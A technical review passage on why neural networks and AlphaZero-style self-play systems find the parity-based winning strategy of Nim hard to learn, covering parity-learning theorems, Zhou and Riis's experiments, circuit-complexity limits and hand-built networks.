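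If the same pattern held for Nim with one bit per counter, the eights digit on the five-heap board would be far easier to learn than the twos digit, because it depends on one counter rather than ten.

### One fixed parity

The gradient argument applies only when there are many possible targets, so it doesn't cover full parity, which is a single function for each string length. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the string one bit at a time and keeps a memory, can learn full parity. This matters for Nim because its rule is also fixed.

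In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that a fixed parity can also be hard to learn. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights start as random draws from a bell curve, and training adds a little random noise at each step. Such a network with k + 1 hidden units can represent a parity on k bits exactly. But unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large in k, the correlation between its output and the target almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18).

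The proof shows that a unit with random weights has almost no correlation with the parity, so the gradients are tiny and noise dominates them. But when the starting weights have standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only to parities with more than a thousand relevant bits, while training already fails in experiments with 30.

Starting weights matter a great deal. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that a similar network learns full parity to perfect accuracy if every hidden weight starts at either 1 or −1. Each hidden unit then receives a sum that depends only on how many bits match its own pattern of signs, and that number determines the parity. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, the sum no longer gives an exact count. The network still learns if its starting weights vary randomly by up to about 1/n, but the proof suggests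 that much larger variation prevents learning.

### Uneven data

The arguments so far mostly rely on every string being equally likely. If a hidden bit is 1 only one time in ten, the parity of the other hidden bits will match the full parity nine times out of ten.

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) makes parity learnable by using uneven data. Half the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all 1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the rest are random. Because k is odd, each relevant bit in this second half equals the answer. Across all the data, a relevant bit therefore agrees with the answer 75% of the time and an irrelevant one 50% of the time. The first training step is enough to find the relevant bits, and the network learns how to combine them in later steps. The theorem covers only very small subsets, with k growing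 no faster than the tenth root of n, the total number of bits.

Varying the length of the strings can also help. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) describes an OpenAI exercise using an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information for longer. The LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random 50-bit strings, but succeeded when the same number of strings varied in length from 1 to 50 bits. Presumably the short strings taught it the rule for updating its memory, which is the same at any length.

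### Why transformers find parity difficult

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have an additional difficulty. They process the whole string at once, with each position taking a weighted mixture of information from the others. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, under two simplified models of transformers, none can compute parity for strings of every length. Other researchers later showed that layer normalisation, a standard component, removes this limit, but they could not find the solution by training.

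*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation based on *average sensitivity*, the number of bits whose individual change would reverse the answer, averaged over all strings of n bits. Full parity has an average sensitivity of n, because changing any bit reverses the answer. The average is only about √n for a majority vote and 1 for a rule that depends on the first bit alone.

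They proved that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long strings, even tiny random changes to its weights usually alter its answers substantially. A correct setting of the weights is therefore isolated, surrounded by settings that compute quite different functions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and these nearby settings give little indication of where the correct one lies. This explains why learning is difficult, but does not prove that it must fail. Recurrent networks learn parity more easily and often handle strings longer than those they were trained on.

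### Training on intermediate steps

The largest improvement comes from showing the network the intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) splits a parity into pairs. For 32 relevant bits, the network first finds the parity of 16 pairs, then combines those results into eight, and so on until one remains. Each step is a parity of only two values. Among all possible pairs, the parity of the right one always matches the target, while the others match about half the time, so the gradient clearly favours the right pair.

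Kim and Suzuki proved that a simple transformer can learn the whole procedure in a single, suitably large training step if it receives the correct earlier results while learning each later one. They also trained networks on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, in which 8, 16 or 32 of the bits determined the answer. With 32 relevant bits, the network trained only on final answers learned nothing and gave an output close to zero for every string, while the network that also received correct intermediate results solved the problem.

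A third network had to generate its own intermediate results. These improved, but its final answers did not, because errors in the early steps corrupted all the later ones. The network succeeded only when the researchers added a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working.

Two 2026 papers suggest that intermediate steps help networks learn parity. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers trained to write out their steps reached 100% on parity at every length from 8 to 256, but fell to about 50% when the researchers erased the steps. Networks that wrote no steps but were trained on the correct running result at each position solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. On a related task whose answer is also a parity, networks trained only on the final answer were still at chance after 120,000 training steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a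 much better theoretical guarantee for learning full parity when the training data include intermediate steps.

A network may need the intermediate steps only while it is learning. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer that learned a parity on 16 of 30 bits. Training began with all the steps visible, and the researchers then hid half of the remaining steps at each of several stages. The loss jumped each time and then came back down. By the end, the network got every answer right from the input bits alone. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that a network still identified the nine relevant bits out of 20 when the steps were removed one by one.

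These networks could represent the answer without written steps, so the difficulty was finding the right weights. Riis (2026) proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that some more restricted networks cannot compute parity on long strings, however much they are trained.

### What wrong labels do

Zhou and Riis tested how much the wrong labels from early self-play affect learning parity. They trained a single-layer LSTM on strings of 20 to 100 entries, mixing nearly empty strings with fuller ones, as in a game where counters gradually disappear. Each run had up to 7.5 million training steps and counted as a success if accuracy on test strings exceeded 95%. With correct labels, fewer of the ten runs succeeded as the strings grew longer.

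They then made some of the labels wrong. The share of wrong labels started at a chosen level, ρ₀, and fell as the network improved, to imitate a self-play system whose games become more reliable. When the network's accuracy x was above one half, the share was 2ρ₀(1 − x). At 75% accuracy, it would therefore be half of ρ₀.

| String length | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 | The network passed 95% accuracy even with 45% of labels wrong at the start |
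| 100 | More than 5% wrong labels at the start could keep it below 95% |

If errors fall at random, an error rate of ρ multiplies every correlation with the answer by 1 − 2ρ. A rate of 45% leaves a tenth of each correlation, and a rate of 5% leaves nine-tenths. The network had trouble with the long strings after losing only a tenth, so it was probably close to failing on them even without the errors.

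In their later work on Nim, Zhou and Riis cite this experiment as evidence that modest error rates reduce parity learning to random guessing. The published threshold doesn't quite show that, since a network that fell short of 95% accuracy could still have done much better than chance.

### Where self-play on Nim differs

Self-play on Nim violates several assumptions behind these results, and some of the differences make learning easier. Every game starts from the same board and ends with an empty one, so the system sees many positions with only a few counters left. These positions give it easy cases to start from, as the shorter strings did in OpenAI's exercise.

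The tree search also provides more than the result of the game, since near the end it can find the right moves exactly. If the networks learn those moves, the search can use them to find the right moves from slightly earlier positions, and this can repeat back towards the start. This resembles training on intermediate steps, but self-play does not provide the separate digits of the nim-sum, and none of the theorems above covers this kind of feedback.

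Other differences make learning harder. Wrong labels in self-play are spread unevenly, unlike those in the experiment with random errors, because a system that misjudges one type of position may keep playing it badly and producing the same wrong result. The network also has more to learn than one parity. A position is losing only if every digit of the nim-sum is zero, and choosing a move requires knowing which digits to change and which heap can change them.

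The theorems mostly describe how difficulty grows with the length of the string, but the five-heap board has only 25 counters and 3,840 positions. A system could see every position many times and memorise the right moves without learning parity.

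## What happened when self-play systems were trained on Nim?

In September 2017 the logician Harvey Friedman challenged AI researchers, on an email list for logicians called Foundations of Mathematics, to have a computer work out how to play Nim perfectly without being told the winning strategy. People already know the strategy, so a program would have to play perfectly to avoid losing badly to them. Friedman was willing to let the computer know about game trees and play against itself. He was reluctant to give it a large collection of games by a perfect player, because a mathematician discovering the strategy would not have one. He suggested starting with two easy games. One was Nim with two heaps, where the winning move is to make them equal. The other had a single heap from which players take one or two counters, and the winning move is to leave a multiple of three.

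Joe Shipman replied that Nim was a "superb test case", because the right move depends on the whole position and any small change can alter it. To stop a program from searching every position, Shipman wanted dozens or hundreds of heaps, with their sizes written as rows of marks or in some code other than binary. Mossakowski (2017) quoted both messages in a reply, *AI Challenge*, and pointed to DeepMind's earlier work on learning to play video games.

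Zhou and Riis tried something similar on much smaller boards. Their study first appeared in 2022, and the journal *Machine Learning* has since published a revised version, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026). Zhou and Riis had expected Nim to become unlearnable in practice at around 50 heaps, but their system was already failing at seven.

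### The experiment

The researchers wrote their own AlphaZero-style program and trained it separately on three Nim boards. The first had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added heaps of 11 and 13. The network received each position as a row of numbers, with one bit per counter and −1 between heaps.

The policy and value networks shared a single LSTM layer of 128 units, which read the row from one end to the other. Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM because it can represent parity exactly. They found that larger networks did worse and made training less stable.

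The search ran for 50, 60 or 100 rounds per move, depending on the board. In each iteration, the system played 100 games against itself and then trained on them. To vary the games, the program chose its first three moves at random, in proportion to the search's visit counts, and mixed random noise into the policy network's probabilities. The seven-heap run took about 200 hours, much of it spent calculating Elo ratings. The Zhou and Riis code repository lists the hardware for that board as eight processors and one graphics card.

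| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters at the start | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Length of the input | 29 | 41 | 55 |
| Search rounds per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Elo rating | rose quickly | rose more slowly | stopped rising after 420 iterations |
| Policy network | far better than random | smaller advantage | about the same as random |
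| Value network's accuracy | 90% | over 60% | about 50% |

The researchers checked whether the policy network's highest-probability move was one of the winning moves given by the nim-sum. They counted the value network's output as correct if it was positive for a winning position and negative for a losing one. They tested the value network on every position of the five-heap board, but on only 10,000 randomly sampled positions of each larger board.

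The seven-heap system's rating rose even though its networks did no better than chance, possibly because the system learned to play the ends of games. Only 11,298 of the 645,120 positions (less than 2%) have ten counters or fewer. A system could learn all of these and beat its earlier versions more often, but its average accuracy over all positions would hardly change.

### Positions where the search failed

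Zhou and Riis also examined a few positions. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network assigned 97.9% probability to the only winning move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. The value network also evaluated this move correctly.

Suppose the first player instead makes the mistake of taking two counters from the heap of seven. The second player now faces [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], which has a nim-sum of 11, and the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The policy network put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight. Taking eight leaves [1, 3, 5, 5, 1], and the first player can then win by taking the heap of three.

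The search should correct this sort of mistake, but it never found the winning move, even after 4,194,304 rounds, more than 80,000 times as many as the system used in training. Only 2,880 positions can arise from this one, so an ordinary program working backwards from the end of the game could solve them all almost instantly.

The table shows the share of the search's visits that went to the winning move, here and in a position from the six-heap board.

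| Search rounds | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 4,194,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], take seven from the nine | 1.56% | 0.39% | 0.09% | 0.0015% | 0.00021% |
| [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], take all ten | 4.68% | 1.17% | 0.29% | 53.7% | 99.1% |

In the first position, these shares amount to a single visit in the first 65,536 rounds and about nine visits in 4.2 million. The rule that picks the next move to examine explains how this can happen. For each move m, the search calculates

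score(m) = Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m)),

and follows the move with the highest score. Q(m) is the average value found so far below the move, P(m) is its probability from the policy network, N is the total number of rounds so far, and n(m) is the number already spent on that move. The factor c controls how much the search explores. It was about 0.25 during training and grows slowly in very long searches.

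The winning move was not among the policy network's top four, so its probability was at most 0.2%. For the same number of visits, its bonus was at most 1/480 of the bonus for taking eight. The small bonus doesn't fully explain the result, and the value network probably also got the position after the winning move wrong. If it had evaluated that position correctly, one visit would have given the move an average value close to 1, the highest possible, and the search would have kept returning to it. The network did evaluate the position after taking eight correctly, at −0.99, but that doesn't help much if the estimate for the winning move is bad.

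In the six-heap position, the search did eventually find the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of ten. The policy network's four most probable moves all took counters from that heap but left some behind, and together had 77.6% of the probability. The value network rated three of them as almost certain losses but wrongly gave the fourth an 81% chance of winning. The search could recover because no single move had nearly all the probability.

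This recovery came too late to help in training, where the system had only 60 rounds per move. After 64 rounds, the winning move had received just three visits.

On the seven-heap board, the networks gave hardly any guidance even at the start. The nim-sum is 15, and three of the 49 legal moves win: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of nine instead of three, but that leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses.) Zhou and Riis report that the policy network gave its top move a probability of 4.37%, compared with 2.0% for each move under an even split. Its top four moves all lose. The value network's estimates for those four moves were between −0.02 and 0.003, which means it rated winning and losing as about equally likely after each one.

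Even after 4.2 million rounds, the search had given 1.15% of its visits to taking seven from the heap of eleven and 0.65% to taking eleven from the heap of thirteen, both less than an even share.

The five-heap and seven-heap systems failed in different ways. The five-heap system was close to what Zhou and Riis call a champion. It opened correctly by taking the heap of nine, but it was confidently wrong about [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], a position reached by one wrong opening move. This fits their suggestion that the networks learn more about positions they encounter often, because a system that opens correctly will rarely reach that position in its own games. The seven-heap system had not learned a correct opening, and its failure is better described as not learning than as learning a shortcut.

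### How weak networks produce poor training data

The policy network trains on the search's visit counts, so weak networks also affect what the system learns next. If the policy network's probabilities are nearly equal and the value network's estimates are all close to zero, the search spreads its visits almost evenly across the moves. At the start of the seven-heap game, 100 rounds allow about two visits per move. The policy network then trains on these nearly equal counts, so its probabilities stay nearly equal. Zhou and Riis describe this as a vicious cycle in which a poor policy misleads the search, which then fails to improve the policy.

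The value network learns from the results of games, which can be just as uninformative. In Nim, a player who misses a winning move leaves the other player in a winning position. The result of a game therefore labels a position correctly only if the players make an even number of these mistakes after it.

Suppose a game has five moves left on which a mistake is possible, and the player gets each one wrong 30% of the time. The chance of an even number of mistakes is

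(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.3)⁵) / 2 = 50.5%,

which is barely better than tossing a coin. If the error rate drops to 5%, the label is right about 80% of the time. So good play produces good labels, but the system needs reasonably good labels before it can play well.

To get past this problem, a system has to learn the endings first and work backwards. This seems to have worked reasonably well on the five-heap board, but it is harder on the seven-heap board because correct information has to pass back through more moves. With ten counters left, for example, there are ten legal moves and up to nine replies to each, so 100 rounds cover little more than one move by each player.

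The networks' training losses fell on all three boards, but this is weak evidence that they learned to play Nim correctly. The loss only measures how well the networks predict the search's visit counts and the game results, and both can differ from what perfect play would produce. Zhou and Riis suggest that the seven-heap networks memorised some of these targets, which made the system more competitive against its predecessors but not an expert.

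### Two control experiments

A bug in the program or a badly designed search could have caused the same failures. The revised study includes two controls that help narrow down the cause.

In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural networks with lookup tables. The tables reached about 80% accuracy at both choosing moves and judging positions. Their accuracy at choosing moves was roughly twice the network's.

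This is fairly good evidence that the network was a large part of the problem. The search and the self-play games could produce data good enough for a table to learn from, but the network did not learn as well from them. A table also has an advantage on a small board, because learning about one position cannot disturb what it has stored about another. It would not help on the boards Shipman had in mind, where new positions would keep coming up.

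The second control used a partisan version of Nim, in which the two players have different legal moves. The same kind of system made poor progress on ordinary Nim over hundreds of iterations but mastered this version within ten, so it could clearly learn a game of this general type.

It is less clear that sharing the counters made ordinary Nim difficult, because giving players different moves can also make the winning rule much simpler. If each player could take counters only from their own heaps, for instance, the player with more counters would win by taking one at a time. A network can learn to compare two totals far more easily than to compute a nim-sum, and a rough estimate of the totals is usually enough. A better control would be a partisan game whose winning rule also depended on parity.

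### What the value network's scores mean

The value network was 90% accurate on the five-heap board, the same accuracy it would get by labeling every position as winning. Losing positions are even rarer on the other boards, so this constant answer would be more accurate there.

| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing positions | 384 | 3,456 | 41,472 |
| Share of all positions | 10% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
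| Score for always answering "winning" | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| Value network's score | 90% | over 60% | about 50% |

The baselines for six and seven heaps assume that every position was equally likely to be in the test. Zhou and Riis describe their 10,000 positions only as "randomly sampled", which could mean something else. If they took positions from random games, the share of losing positions would probably differ. If they chose equal numbers of winning and losing positions, always answering "winning" would score 50%.

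The conclusion about seven heaps holds either way. Because the players take turns, about half of the labels from self-play are losses however well the system plays. A network that had learned only this proportion would give estimates close to zero, as the seven-heap network did at the start of the game. If some estimates are slightly positive and others slightly negative, with no relation to the right answer, the network will score about 50% on any of these tests. It could have scored 93.6% on a uniform sample by always answering "winning", but nothing in its training would have taught it that.

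The six-heap score is harder to interpret. On a uniform sample, a network that ignored the position and randomly answered "winning" 62% of the time would score 60%. On a balanced sample, a score above 60% would mean the network had learned a little about Nim.

On the five-heap board, the network did not always answer "winning". It correctly judged that taking the heap of nine leaves the opponent in a losing position, and that taking the single counter does not. We can't tell from the overall score how often it got such distinctions right, because a network that recognised 94% of the winning positions and only half of the losing ones would also score about 90%.

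The same problem affects the first control. If the lookup tables were tested on a uniform sample of positions, their 80% accuracy at judging positions was lower than always answering "winning" would have scored. Their accuracy at choosing moves is more convincing, because no constant answer does well on that task. At the start of the seven-heap game, only about 6% of legal moves are winning moves.

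### Scale, design and diagnosis

The system also got much less practice with each position on the larger boards. If each iteration used 100 games, and the games were about as long as random ones (10, 13 and 16 moves on the three boards), then over 500 iterations the system would have met 500,000 positions on the five-heap board, counting repeats. That is about 130 for each possible position, compared with about 14 on the six-heap board and just over one on the seven-heap board.

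The real coverage must have been less even than this, since every game starts from the same position and many other positions may never have come up. Zhou and Riis say the system would see most seven-heap positions several times if it explored the whole board, but it probably didn't with this amount of training. The seven-heap system may have failed partly because it had too little data. Testing this would require a longer run.

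The choice of network may also have made the game harder to learn than necessary. The order of the heaps doesn't affect the nim-sum, so [0, 1, 2, 0, 0] and [0, 2, 1, 0, 0] have the same value. An LSTM reads the heaps in order and has to learn from examples that swapping them doesn't change the value. A different network could have this symmetry built in, but Zhou and Riis leave other designs to future work.

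Zhou and Riis also didn't test Gumbel AlphaZero, a later version of the algorithm whose method of choosing moves to search is meant to improve the policy more reliably. They doubt that it would solve the problem, because it still depends on the value network's estimates. They report that changing the system's settings made little difference, but acknowledge that they would need a much more thorough search of designs and settings before blaming the method itself. They present the experiments as an illustration of the difficulties, not as proof that AlphaZero-style systems can't master Nim.

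Zhou and Riis's explanation of the failure is not entirely consistent. In the earlier version, they say that parity is not yet the problem on small boards, because a network can easily learn the parity of seven bits, one for each heap. But their network received one entry per counter, so the ones digit of the nim-sum on the seven-heap board is the parity of up to 49 entries, which is much harder to learn.

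The revised version attributes more of the failure to the limited "representational capacity" of AlphaZero-style systems. That seems too strong for these experiments. The researchers used an LSTM because it can represent parity, and the results don't show that this LSTM was unable to represent the winning rule, only that it didn't learn the rule in training.

Zhou and Riis also extend their conclusion to other impartial games because each is equivalent to Nim. The Sprague–Grundy theorem establishes this equivalence, but not how easily a network can learn from a particular board. Chomp is also impartial, and the AlphaZero-style systems that Kong and colleagues trained on square Chomp boards won by copying the opponent's moves. This simple pattern was enough, even though computing the Grundy numbers of Chomp positions is much harder than computing a nim-sum.

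No independent group appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the Nim experiments. Riis has done further work on the problem, and his web page *Nim* reports that a network shown only the current position tends to stay near chance. This supports the original finding, but it comes from one of the same researchers.

Other researchers could settle at least the question about the five-heap score fairly easily. The Zhou and Riis repository includes the trained models, so they could run the five-heap network on all 3,840 positions and count its errors on winning and losing positions separately.

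## Can a neural network represent the Nim strategy, and what helps it?

A network can fail at Nim because no setting of its weights plays correctly, or because training doesn't find a setting that does. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that these two failures look the same from the outside, since accuracy never reaches a reasonable level in either case. A network can also play perfectly on one board and fail on a larger one.

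A single Nim board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough network can store the right move for each in its weights, as Garrido Merchán notes. It is harder to say how fast the network has to grow as the board grows.

### Why shallow circuits can't compute parity

Riis approaches this question through circuit complexity, which studies how many simple logic gates a calculation needs. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.

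Parity is not in AC⁰. This is easiest to see with two layers, where many AND gates feed a single OR gate that outputs 1 when the parity is odd. Each AND gate outputs 1 when particular bits have particular values. If a gate left out one bit, it would still output 1 after that bit flipped, even though the parity had changed. So each AND gate needs every bit as input, and outputs 1 for only one string. Half of all strings have odd parity, so n bits need 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or about 16.8 million for the 25 counters of the five-heap board.

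Extra layers reduce this number, but with any fixed number of layers it still grows faster than every power of n. Mathematicians proved this in the 1980s by fixing most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will then almost certainly receive a 0, which fixes its output at 0, and an OR gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1, which fixes its output at 1. The remaining gates depend on so few bits that the bottom two layers can swap order, and one of them then merges with the layer above. Repeating this a few times eliminates almost all of the circuit. Parity still depends on every unfixed bit, so the circuit can't have been computing it.

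### The theorem and its limits

Riis applies this result to a restricted kind of neural network. Each unit outputs 0 or 1. It may first negate some of its inputs, then it adds the weights of the inputs that equal 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. All weights and thresholds come from the list 0, 1/D, 2/D, …, W/D, where D and W stay fixed as the board grows.

The smallest nonzero weight is 1/D and the largest threshold is W/D, so W active inputs with nonzero weights are always enough to switch a unit on. The unit therefore computes the same function as an OR gate over groups of at most W inputs. With W = 3 and 100 inputs, there are at most 166,750 such groups, and the number grows roughly as the cube of the number of inputs. If the network has a fixed number of layers and not too many units, replacing each unit in this way gives an AC⁰ circuit, so the network can't compute parity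 on long strings.

The argument applies to Nim through boards with one heap of two and many single counters, where the only winning move depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even. A network that always found this move would be computing parity, so no network of this kind that sees only the current position can play optimally on boards of every size.

Riis is careful about how little this covers. Ordinary networks escape the theorem because their thresholds can grow with the number of inputs. If s is the number of ones in a string of n bits, then

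parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …,

with n terms in all. For three ones, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The 25 counters need only 25 units, but their thresholds run from 0 to 24. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* relies on the same fact, that ordinary networks can represent parity with a size proportional to n.

The theorem also doesn't describe training, and it can't explain a failure on one particular board. It doesn't apply to Zhou and Riis's system, which used an LSTM, because an LSTM takes more steps on a longer input. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what a shallow network lacks. Riis gives three ways to supply it, and the proof checker Lean has verified all three constructions.

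### Showing the previous position

A Nim move changes only one heap. If the nim-sum was zero before the opponent moved, the change in that heap gives the new nim-sum directly.

The position [1, 2, 3] has nim-sum zero. Suppose the opponent removes one counter from the heap of three, leaving [1, 2, 2]. The change in that heap is 3 ⊕ 2 = 1, so the player now needs a heap that gets smaller when XORed with 1. A heap of two would become 2 ⊕ 1 = 3, which is not a legal move, but the heap of one becomes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Removing it leaves [2, 2], which has nim-sum zero again.

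A shallow network can follow this rule if its input includes both positions. It compares each heap with its earlier size, and since only one heap differs, it doesn't need to count anything across all the heaps. Riis's version needs at most 42 layers, however many heaps there are.

Matching the opponent's change works only if the previous nim-sum was zero. If it was 5, matching the change would bring it back to 5, and the opponent would still be winning. The difficult part is checking that it was zero, because that requires working out parities across the whole board, which is the problem the network was supposed to avoid.

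The rule also provides no opening move. Riis gives the example of a single heap of two, where taking both counters wins at once. A player with nothing to match might take one counter by default, and the opponent would then win by taking the other. The rule can preserve a winning advantage, but the player needs another method to gain it.

Riis tested this on boards of 20 heaps, each with up to 15 counters and written as four binary digits. To make each training example, a program started from a random winning position, made a winning move, and then made a random move for the opponent. The label listed every winning reply. One network received only the final position, while the other also received the position before the opponent's move. Both had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained on 800,000 of the one million examples.

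| Passes through the training data | Accuracy with both positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

The network that saw only the current position stayed between 7.5% and 8.1% at every saved stage. Riis gives no figure for random play, but it should be about 7%, since a typical board of this size has around 150 legal moves and about ten of them win. So this network had learned almost nothing, even though the heap sizes were written in binary and the labels were all correct.

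This was probably a failure of training. The formula above needs 20 units for each of the four binary digits, or 80 in total, and the first hidden layer had 256. But Riis doesn't show that the whole rule for choosing a move would fit in the rest of the network.

The network that saw both positions also had trouble with one digit. After 23 passes, it chose the wrong move in 46,206 of 100,000 test positions, and in all but two of these, its only error was in the ones digit of the change it made. Almost all of its later improvement came from getting this digit right.

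The result comes from one training run per network. In every example, the program had already made the winning move that brought the nim-sum to zero, so the 99.998% measures how well the network keeps a won position, not how well it plays Nim. The test boards also came from the same generator as the training boards. In self-play on Chomp, where no teacher sets up the previous position, Kong and colleagues found that adding earlier positions to the input did not solve the problem.

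### Playing out games with several policies

Riis's second construction works from any position. It uses rollouts, simulated games in which both sides follow a fixed policy to the end, with one policy for each binary digit. The ones policy always takes a single counter. The twos policy takes two counters from a heap of at least two, and switches to single counters when no such heap remains. The fours policy does the same with four.

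The first player wins a rollout exactly when the number of moves is odd. From [1, 2, 4], the rollouts go as follows:

| Policy | Full-size moves | Single counters left over | Total moves | First player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 | 0 | 7 | wins |
| Twos | 3 | 1 | 4 | loses |
| Fours | 1 | 3 | 4 | loses |

Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the ones policy gives the ones digit of the nim-sum, which is 1. Each other policy gives the XOR of its own digit and the ones digit, because the leftover single counters also affect the total. The twos and fours digits are therefore both 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, which makes the nim-sum 111 in binary, or 7. Since 4 ⊕ 7 = 3, the winning move is to take one counter from the heap of four.

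A shallow network can choose each simulated move, but with twenty heaps of 15 counters, the four policies need 740 simulated moves for each real one. With just one of the policies, the player learns only one binary digit of information about the nim-sum. Riis proves that on boards with many heaps of this size, a shallow network given only that digit will find a winning move at most about two times in 15. This limit applies to his restricted set-up, not to tree search in general.

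He also trained a network on 200,000 examples to imitate the four policies needed for four-digit heaps. A simple controller ran the rollouts in order and classified the position as winning as soon as the first player won one of them. On 2,000 test positions, half of them losing, it classified every one correctly. Accuracy was 76.8% with only the ones policy, because that policy misses every winning position whose nim-sum is even.

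Despite the perfect score, the network has a serious problem. Its rollouts for the fours and eights policies had the correct result in only 73% and 74% of positions. The controller could only get the 1,000 losing positions right if every rollout was correct there, so all the errors must have been in winning positions. Each of the two policies was therefore wrong in more than half of the winning positions. In 536 winning positions, the controller stopped after the ones policy, so errors in the other policies had no effect. A player that used the same rollouts to reconstruct the nim-sum and choose a move would often have gone wrong.

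### Reading one heap at a time

The third construction is a recurrent network that reads the heaps in order and keeps a running nim-sum. For [7, 5, 12], the stored value goes from 0 to 7, then to 7 ⊕ 5 = 2, and then to 2 ⊕ 12 = 14. The network then reads the heaps again and picks the first one that gets smaller when combined with 14. This takes 42 steps on a board with 20 heaps. Each step is simple, but the number of steps grows with the board, which the theorem doesn't allow.

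Riis didn't train a recurrent network, but the deep learning researcher John Schulman had tried something similar in 2017. In letters that Shipman (2017) replied to in *NIM/Deep Learning*, Schulman suggested giving a recurrent network one heap at a time. He trained two designs on correct nim-sums, with up to ten heaps of five binary digits each. Both learned to approximate the nim-sum, one of them five times faster than the other. He had not tried self-play, which he expected to need a huge number of games, though he saw no fundamental reason why it should fail.

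Shipman objected that giving the network binary heap sizes is "cheating". Binary largely separates the columns for the network, which then only has to learn the same small update for each one. Zhou and Riis's LSTM was also recurrent, but it received one entry per counter and learned from the results of its own games. It failed, so recurrence isn't enough by itself. We don't know how much of the difference in results comes from the notation and how much from the labels, because nobody seems to have changed one without the other.

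### Writing the weights by hand

Another way to separate what a network can represent from what it can learn is to skip training. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Garrido Merchán's networks. It could run code and solve small games exhaustively, but it couldn't use gradient descent.

The Nim network covers three heaps of up to seven counters. It is built on an identity for two bits,

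a ⊕ b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

The network applies this to each binary digit to get the nim-sum s, then computes the size h ⊕ s that each heap h would need. It has 24 outputs, one for each combination of heap and new size. An output gets a high score if it is a legal move to the required size, a low score if it is a legal move to any other size, and a large penalty if it is illegal.

The network has 4,323 weights and no stored exceptions, and it is exact on all 512 positions. It wins from each of the 448 winning positions against every possible sequence of replies. Six more attempts, by models from three companies, also produced exact Nim networks. Five small open models, each with no tools and one main attempt, all failed. The largest wrote a network of the right shape but left its weights at random values.

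The same method was much less economical for Wythoff's game, in which a player may also take equal numbers from both heaps.

| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions | Exceptions per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps up to 7 | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two heaps up to 7 | 64 | 57 | 890 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 18 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 boxes | 4,095 | 556 | 136 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | 7 |
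| Othello, 4 × 4 | 45,387 | 2,537 | 56 |

All six networks play perfectly. The number of exceptions has little to do with the size of the game. It depends more on how often a short list of tactics picks the right move, and also on which model writes the list. A list written by another model, Claude Opus 5, needed 367 exceptions for Dots and Boxes instead of 556.

Two chess endgames were harder. The network for king and rook against king never made an illegal move, and it delivered mate in 84.9% of the positions where mate in one was possible. But it won only 0.57% of full games against an opponent that chose the most awkward replies. The network for king and queen against king found every mate in one but won only 9.13% of full games.

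Garrido Merchán at first attributed this to the network's inability to search ahead. Opus 5 then built versions that stored the distance to mate for every position, and these forced mate from all 175,168 rook positions and all 144,508 queen positions. A network without search can therefore represent perfect play in both endgames, although the models didn't find a compact way to do it.

### Why a formula may still need a large network

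Wythoff's game has a formula too. A position is losing exactly when its heaps have sizes ⌊nφ⌋ and ⌊nφ²⌋ for some whole number n, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. The first few losing pairs are (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7).

Garrido Merchán argues that no ReLU network of fixed size can compute this formula for every n. Such a network computes a function made of a limited number of straight pieces. The values of ⌊nφ⌋ go up by 1 or 2 in an order that never repeats, because φ is irrational, so larger heaps need more pieces. The network for Wythoff's game avoids the calculation by storing an answer for each of the 57 winning positions.

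The figure of 890 per thousand applies to this table, and a smaller table might be enough. Garrido Merchán also puts the requirement at one unit per losing position, which would be only seven units on this board.

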